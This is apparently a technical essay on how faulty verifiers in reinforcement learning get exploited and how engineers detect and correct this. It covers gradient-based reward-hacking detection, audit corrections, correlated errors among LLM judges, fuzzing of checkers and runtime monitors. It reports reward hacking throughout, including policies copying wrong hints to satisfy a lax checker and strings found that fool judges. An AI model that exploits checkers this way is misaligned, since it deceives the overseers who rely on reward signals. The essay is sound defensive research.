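People do find exploits by reading logs. Tan spotted the program that always returned 0, and Prakash and colleagues spotted the lithium–oxygen compounds with implausibly low energies. These cases don't contradict the theorems, because both relied on knowledge the verifier lacked. Tan knew what the program was supposed to do, and Prakash and colleagues knew what energies are realistic.

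*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to calculate how the policy's parameters would have to change to make each output more likely. It compresses each result into a short list of numbers and uses these to sort the outputs into two clusters. These steps need only the training record, but they don't show which cluster contains the exploits. An expert decides that by reading the 16 most typical outputs from each cluster. In the experiments, strong language models played the expert.

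On logic and programming tasks, the method reached an F1 score of around 80%. (F1 combines the share of flagged outputs that are exploits with the share of exploits that get flagged.) A language model that only read the policy's reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming. This is good evidence that the record can contain a useful grouping of outputs. Swapping the true labels would leave that grouping the same and could change only the expert's interpretation of it.

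The exploits in those experiments were leaked answers and lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which a careful reader can recognize without specialist knowledge. A verifier's wrong model is harder to recognize if the reader shares it. An expert who also neglects drag would find nothing wrong with a derivation ending in 3.03 seconds.

### What an audit adds

An audit reveals an output's true label, which rules out every assignment that contradicts it. If the audit finds program A wrong, only the law that rounds down remains. If it finds program A right, the other two laws remain.

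Moya and colleagues use audits of accepted outputs to change the direction of training, a method they call projected audit correction.

1. Estimate g, the direction in which a change of the parameters raises the probability of acceptance fastest. Ordinary training follows this direction.
2. Audit some accepted outputs, and use the errors found to estimate h, the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. If each accepted output has a one-in-four chance of an audit, each error found counts four times.
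3. Remove the part of h that points along g. This leaves h⊥ = h − (g·h/|g|²)g.
4. Update the parameters in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Subtracting h directly could also slow the growth of acceptance and suppress right outputs, because all outputs share the same parameters. The projection in step 3 prevents the correction from changing how fast acceptance grows. If there are no false negatives, whatever the correction takes from the growth of accepted errors therefore goes to right outputs. With audits that cover all accepted errors, the probability of an accepted error changes at the rate

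dp_H/dt = h·g − λ|h⊥|².

It falls when λ|h⊥|² is greater than h·g, meaning that the correction outweighs the push that the verifier's reward gives to errors.

The three-output policy illustrates the difference. It gives probability 0.1 to the right output, 0.3 to the accepted error and 0.6 to the rejected output. The table shows how fast each probability changes at these values, with λ = 10 for both corrections.

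| Update | Right output | Accepted error | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's reward alone | +0.014 | +0.079 | −0.094 |
| Correction without projection | −0.004 | −0.695 | +0.698 |
| Projected correction | +0.118 | −0.025 | −0.094 |

Without projection, probability moves from the accepted error mainly to the rejected output. With projection, the error becomes less likely only when λ exceeds about 7.6. A much weaker correction, with λ above about 0.87, is enough to reduce the error's share of accepted outputs, because right outputs then gain probability faster than errors do.

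Moya and colleagues also bound that share, q, over a whole stretch of training:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

D is the strongest pressure towards errors during that time, and κ is the correction's minimum effectiveness. The initial errors fade, but continuing pressure can leave a remainder of error that shrinks as λκ grows. The bound requires the audits to cover every accepted error that the policy produces and the correction to remain effective as the policy changes. Auditing only some errors can still work if those errors point in a similar direction to the rest.

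### Experiments with audits

Moya and colleagues first tried the correction on small policies that choose from a fixed list of outputs, where they could calculate every gradient exactly. With a neural network as the policy, projected correction made errors rarer and correct outputs more common. Correction without projection at first made both rarer, and the verifier's reward alone made errors more common. Many errors remained when they audited a small fraction of the possible outputs, but auditing larger fractions brought errors close to zero.

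They then returned to the digit-replacement task, in which a small Qwen model had learned to copy a wrong hint because the verifier checks only the last two digits. Each run of 20 rounds produced 320 outputs. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Right outputs | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
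| Projected correction, every accepted output audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, every accepted output audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them, and lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. The policy improved faster with projection, but its final result was no better. After five rounds with full audits, the policy was right 85.0% of the time with projection and 65.6% without it.

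The experiment is strong evidence that a modest number of true labels can reverse the effect of a bad verifier, but the conditions were favourable. A program supplied perfect audit labels, the policy already knew how to produce right outputs, and most errors came from one habit, so each audit gave information about many other outputs. Moya and colleagues compared the correction only with GRPO and the unprojected version, so the results don't show whether the correction beats simply replacing the verifier's verdict with the audit's label wherever there is one.

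For the light ball, the verifier rejects the correct answer. If the training set contains only light balls, every accepted answer is wrong, so p_H equals p and h equals g. Step 3 then removes all of h, which leaves no correction. Without projection, the update becomes (1 − λ)g. A λ above 1 reverses training and pushes the policy towards rejected answers in general, including 5.00 seconds as well as 3.60. Audits of accepted answers can reveal that 3.03 is wrong, but auditors would have to check rejected answers to find out that 3.60 is right.

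### Agreement among several verifiers

Engineers could also compare the verifier with other verifiers, which is cheaper than measuring the real world. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q sources of reward information are corrupt, more than 2q sources are enough to recover the true reward, because the accurate ones form a majority. With at most one faulty verifier, for example, three are enough. Without such a limit, they note, nobody can tell whether no source is corrupt or all are corrupt in a consistent way.

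Three simulators that all leave out drag are corrupt in this way. Even if they come from different companies and share no code, all three will give 3.03 seconds for the light ball. Their agreement is evidence against programming bugs, which would probably differ between simulators, but it is not evidence that drag is negligible.

Language-model judges also share errors, although nobody wrote a common theory into them. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. The figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The number of effective votes is

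n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, it is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. For simulators whose only errors come from the same missing term, ρ is 1, so any number of them counts as one.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

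Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 1.99, on a set of comparisons between two responses with fixed answers. Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped, since their average error correlation was 0.389, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same developer.

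Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges, and each was right on 91–93% of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges counted as 1.41 effective votes, a measure of how much independent information a panel contains. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six frontier models raised the count from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the count does not predict accuracy. By majority vote, the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of comparisons and the three frontier judges on 93.3%.

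Averaging numerical answers has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes 15 models that made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. If their biases had been independent, averaging across the models would have shrunk the bias by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15, but in the main analysis the bias did not shrink at all. The models may have learned the same mistakes from similar text, but errors in the answer key would have produced the same pattern.

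Training is especially risky when the judge makes the same mistakes as the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own developer or family. In training, such a judge would reward the policy for mistakes that both already make.

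Disagreement between verifiers is more informative than agreement. If one simulator includes drag and another leaves it out, they will give different verdicts on the light ball, and at least one will be wrong. Comparing them provides information that the training record lacks, but someone still has to drop a ball to find out which simulator is right.

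## How to test a verifier's assumptions

Dropping a ball tests the physics in a verifier but not the code that calculates it. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that they are the right equations for the real system. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) credits the engineer Patrick Roache with describing the two as "solving the equations right" and "solving the right equations". A verifier in RLVR needs both. The falling-ball checker passes verification if it returns 3.03 seconds for a 45-metre drop, as the vacuum formula does, but it fails validation for light balls because that formula ignores air resistance.

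*Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) says that verification has to come before validation. In the falling-ball example, suppose a programmer types 6.9 instead of 9.81 for g. The vacuum formula then gives 3.61 seconds for a 45-metre drop, and a stopwatch test with the light ball appears to confirm it, because the typing error hides the missing drag.

Verification and validation both have official standards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up its first committee on them in 2001 and approved a guide for solid mechanics in 2006. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, contains 43 requirements, with separate sections on verification and validation. It specifies what engineers must do and report but lets them choose the methods. It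 is mainly meant to reduce the risk of decisions that rely on models. Training against a model is a more demanding use, because it steers the policy towards whatever the model overrates.

### Assumptions as testable statements

Testing the claim that air resistance is small requires specifying how small. The table restates four assumptions of the vacuum formula as ranges for a 45-metre drop. Within each range, the real fall time stays within 5% of the calculated one.

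| Assumption | Testable statement | A case outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| No drag | gh/v² is below about 0.30 | A tennis ball |
| The ball starts at rest | Its vertical speed at release is below about 1.4 m/s | A ball thrown down at 3 m/s |
| Normal gravity | g is between 8.9 and 10.8 m/s² | A drop on the Moon |
| Nothing interrupts the fall | The ball touches nothing before the ground | A ball that clips a branch |

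These ranges apply only when the other assumptions hold exactly. If gh/v² is 0.2 and someone tosses the ball upwards at 1 m/s, these values meet both conditions. But each effect lengthens the fall by about 3.4%, and together they lengthen it by more than 5%.

*Igloo* (Sprenger, Klenze and colleagues, 2020), a paper on software verification, states its assumptions unusually clearly. Its proofs about distributed systems hold only if the real environment, including libraries and hardware, conforms to the paper's model of it, the components are set up correctly, and the proof tools are sound. To test the first condition, an engineer would have to break it into smaller claims, for example about whether the network can alter a message. NASA's handbook for applying its standard (2026) has a section on the limits of a validated model and an appendix on statements of what a model may be used for.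 A developer could attach a similar statement to a verifier.

### What each test can find

| Test | A fault it could find in the falling-ball checker | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases from outside the model | A recorded tennis-ball drop contradicts the reference time | Errors in cases nobody has recorded |
| Equivalent rewrites of right answers | The checker accepts "3.03 s" but rejects "3,030 ms" | Missing drag, since every rewrite gives the same time |
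| Fuzzing | It accepts "3.03 s, or possibly 7 s" | Missing drag, if the comparison checker also lacks it |
| Vacuity and counterexample checks | Its specification accepts any positive time | A false law that is precise and consistent |
| A verifier with different assumptions | A checker with drag disagrees about the light ball | Errors that both checkers share |
| A policy trained to find accepted errors | It proposes a foam ball for the timing device | Errors it never reaches or that nobody can recognize |
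| Physical experiment | The light ball takes 3.60 s | Balls and heights nobody tries |
| Expert review | A physicist notices that the equation has no drag term | Assumptions the expert shares |

### Rewrites and fuzzing

Equivalent-answer tests are a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether two results have the expected relationship when nobody knows what either result should be. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a factorial program, whose result for n + 1 should be n + 1 times its result for n.

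In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested programs that check mathematical answers by applying 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers. Some changes could not alter an answer's meaning, so a checker that rejected the result had made a mistake, and no person had to judge the case. Others deliberately altered the meaning, to test whether checkers would accept wrong answers.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
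|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Fractions not in lowest terms, which it could not parse |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, and the two versions disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Adding a full stop to a correct answer could get it rejected. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the percentages cover somewhat different sets. They also aren't error rates for training, because a policy does not write all these variants equally often.

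The changes that altered the meaning also revealed the cause of the off-by-one errors that Gupta and Joshi report. The checker in the second row allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. Its false positive rate across all off-by-one answers was 16%, which does not show that threshold.

All the rewrites start from the reference answer, so they cannot show that the reference is wrong. A tester can catch some of these errors by checking a relation that comes from outside the verifier's model. For example, when two balls of the same size fall from the same height through air, the lighter one takes longer. The vacuum checker gives both the same reference time, so the tester can tell it is wrong without measuring either fall.

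Fuzzing a verifier means giving it many odd or malformed inputs to see where it goes wrong. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately lax checkers for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs, and a strict version of each. The lax arithmetic checker accepted any response whose first number was right, even if its final answer was wrong. On average, the lax checkers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none.

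Because Ray planted the bugs, these rates don't show how common such bugs are. The comparison is more useful for showing which repair matters. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the arithmetic checker's false positives from 100 of 120 to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. Ray also ran an existing tool-call validator on 80 wrong calls. It accepted none, but it had failed to parse any of them, so its perfect score wasn't evidence that it could recognise wrong calls. Ray notes that the strict checkers' false-positive rate of zero applies only to the generated cases.

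### Checks on specifications

A vacuity check looks for a proof that succeeds only because the theorem's hypotheses contradict each other. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, do this in Lean by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and rerunning the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory. A statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted the check. A language model had judged the statement faithful to its source, but its hypotheses were contradictory. The check needs a finished proof, and it can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

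Mei and Douglas combine it with two other checks. One calculates both sides of an equation at sample points, which catches a wrong sign but can miss a single exceptional point. In the other, one language model translates the Lean statement back into English and a second compares the translation with the source. They tested the combination on 471 statements about special functions, some with planted mistakes. Of the statements it accepted, 4.8% were wrong, compared with 15.7% for a single judgement by GPT-5.5. But it also wrongly flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5.

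Vacuity checks also work on ordinary software. In Amazon's verified C library, Priya and colleagues found a check that could never fail because it would run only if a number was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5. Amazon's coverage reports, which list the lines that a test executes, had not revealed this, possibly for years.

Counterexample checks detect specifications that are too weak. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a program on an input, changes the output to something the program cannot produce, and checks whether the specification still allows it. Suppose a program returns the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, this specification allows 100 as well as the correct answer, 5. *SpecRL* then uses the share of impossible outputs that a specification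 rejects as a reward for writing stronger specifications.

This method assumes the program is correct. If the program calculates fall times with the vacuum formula, the method treats 3.60 seconds as an impossible result for the light ball and rewards a specification for rejecting it.

### Tests that use outside knowledge

A known case tests a model only if the model could plausibly fail on it. A hundred recorded drops of steel balls would all agree with the vacuum formula, so they would not reveal that it leaves out air resistance. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* observes that published validation often compares simulations with experiments on a single stylized benchmark, and such a benchmark could have the same weakness.

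Comparing two verifiers helps most when their assumptions differ. Amazon's specification mistakenly tied a memory block's validity to the length of its contents instead of its capacity. The original proofs could not reveal this because they also assumed that memory allocation always succeeded. Priya and colleagues' tool modelled memory differently, which helped expose the mistake.

A policy trained to find errors that the verifier accepts can search where testers would not think to look. Ray ran a simple search that kept and varied whatever the careless arithmetic checker rewarded. By the end, the search's average reward was 0.967, but the strict checker accepted only 15.4% of its answers. To find errors in the verifier's model, engineers could reward a policy only for outputs that the verifier accepts and a check with different physics rejects.

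Failing to find an error is weak evidence that none exists. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who retrained a language-model judge on strings known to fool it. False positives in later training runs fell from an average of 655 to 42, but a new search found strings that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

Experiments are the most direct test, but smaller errors take more trials to detect. Suppose a stopwatch reading has a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. One drop of the light ball gives a time nearly three standard deviations from the vacuum prediction. At the edge of the validity range, the difference is only 0.15 seconds, so testers would need to average about 16 drops to get equally strong evidence. Averaging that many reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 seconds.

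Experts use their time more efficiently when they review statements that automatic checks have flagged. Mei and Douglas provisionally treated a set of 617 statements from research-level Lean projects as correct, then had experts review the ones that their checks flagged. The experts confirmed 205 defects.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose auditors check n of the policy's outputs at random and find no wrong verdict. If the verifier's error rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper bound on the error rate with 95% confidence:

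p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n.

| Audits without an error | Upper bound on error rate | Chance of missing a 10% subgroup entirely | Chance of missing a 1% subgroup entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4.2% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | practically 0 | 4.9% |

So 300 audits that turn up no verifier errors bound the error rate at about 1%, but only for outputs like those in the sample. In the timing-device example, the verifier was right about all 1,000 of the engineers' designs. That would bound its error rate at 0.3% for similar designs, but not for foam balls.

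Random sampling also puts most of the audits on common cases. If one output in ten concerns a light ball, 300 random audits will include only about 30 light balls. If those are clean, the error rate for light balls could still be as high as 9.5%. Auditors can instead stratify, dividing the outputs into groups and sampling each one separately. They can base the groups on the listed assumptions, for example by separating balls with gh/v² above 0.30 from those below. Bounding the error rate within a group at 10% takes 29 clean audits, and bounding it at 1% takes 299. Each group should include rejected answers as well as accepted ones, because the verifier rejects the light ball's true time.

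A stratified sample needs weighting. If auditors check 150 dense balls and 150 light ones and find that the verifier is wrong about every light one, half the audits show an error, but the verifier's overall error rate is 10%, because only a tenth of the outputs concern light balls.

Audits also go out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a strong one. Repeated rounds of auditing need higher confidence in each bound, because with ten separate rounds at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach about 40%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires 99.5% confidence in each round, which takes about 530 clean audits per round for a bound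 of 1%.

### Checking the model during use

Some systems can compare their model with reality while they run. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains why a proof alone is not enough for a machine such as a car. Renaming a file about a bouncing ball "car" and proving it safe does not make a car safer. A method called ModelPlex addresses this problem by turning a verified model into a monitor, a small program that compares successive measurements with what the model allows. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that only measurements can show whether a model represents its environment faithfully.

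For a ball in flight without drag, the monitor's main condition is

2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²,

where x is the height and v the velocity at one measurement, and x⁺ and v⁺ are their values at the next. It expresses the rule that a falling ball gains exactly as much energy of motion as it loses in height. If the monitor compares the light ball's release with the moment just before it lands, the left side is −883 and the right side −356, so the monitor reports a violation. Early in the fall the difference is much harder to see. After one metre the ball is moving at 4.38 m/s, and the model predicts 4.43.

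Platzer's own bouncing-ball model fails this kind of test. To simplify the proof, he assumed that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, but real balls always lose some.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes using ModelPlex to detect when a real robot departs from its model. A monitor can also check each action that a trained policy proposes, and switch to a safe fallback if the action breaks the model's rules. According to Platzer, adding the monitor only after training can lower performance, because the policy was trained without its interventions. If the monitor runs during training, the policy gets early warning of unsafe actions but may come to depend on the monitor.

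Monitors need real measurements. In a simulator that leaves out drag, the ball obeys the vacuum equations, so the monitor never reports a violation. If a policy only outputs a fall time, someone has to drop a real ball and time it to give the monitor data to check.

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) deal with uncertainty about the model by starting with several candidates, each with its own safety proof and monitor. The system then repeats three steps.

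1. It takes only actions that every remaining candidate counts as safe.
2. It observes what happens.
3. It discards every candidate that the observation contradicts.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if at least one candidate model is accurate from the start. A variant gives priority to actions for which the models predict different outcomes, so it eliminates wrong models sooner. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which the car responded to commands either more strongly or less strongly than expected. In 1,000 training episodes, the car crashed 204 fewer times than it did with an earlier method that used a single model.

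The guarantee depends on the initial list of candidate models. If the candidates for the falling ball are the vacuum formula and drag equations with terminal speeds of 20 and 40 m/s, one accurately timed 45-metre drop of the light ball leaves only the 20 m/s equation. But if every candidate is a vacuum formula with a different value of g, as in domain randomization over gravity, a 45-metre drop and a 12-metre drop together eliminate them all, because no single value fits both. The basic algorithm, as Fulton and Platzer write it, allows any action that no remaining model rules out, so an empty list allows every action. Their theorem excludes this case by assuming that the list includes an accurate model. An engineer who cannot make that assumption should add a rule that stops the system when the list is empty.

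### What to do about a known error

Once engineers know where a verifier's model fails, they can withhold reward there. For questions about given balls, they can remove every task with gh/v² above 0.30. If a tenth of the tasks concern light balls, they lose that tenth, and training no longer rewards 3.03 seconds for a light ball. But on the remaining tasks the verifier accepts answers computed with or without drag, so the policy still has no incentive to learn about drag.

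Withholding reward is harder when the policy chooses the ball, as in the timing device. Giving every light-ball design a reward of zero also penalizes designs that would have worked. Leaving those designs out of the update avoids this penalty, but the crystal generator produced more of the crystals its trainers had left out. Engineers could instead send light-ball designs to a slower checker that accounts for drag.

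Repairing the model is the only one of these remedies that lets the verifier reward right answers about light balls. The falling-ball checker would need the drag equation and each ball's terminal speed. The repair would also add new assumptions, such as still air, and the range over which the new model is valid would need its own tests. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that engineers must review the requirements of NASA's standard after every modification, and describes the process as best suited to high-stakes simulations. After the repair, the policy would need further training.

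Some repairs are cheap. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst test suites in a set of programming tasks removed about half of the expected false positives, and that an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. These figures are probably a poor guide to the cost of repairing a scientific model, because adding a test to a program costs much less than measuring a new physical effect.

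Engineers can also stop training early. In the three-output example, this would have preserved the early gain in right outputs, but only audits could have shown when to stop, because the verifier reward kept rising after that gain peaked. Even at the peak, most outputs would have been errors that the verifier accepted. For the light ball, there may be no early improvement to preserve, because the verifier rewards the false answer from the first step.

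Mixing in correct verdicts lets training continue, as audit correction does, but it can require many of them. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments with trigger words, replacing the faulty verifier with an exact one on every tenth step delayed progress in runs that would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing collapse required an exact verdict on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.
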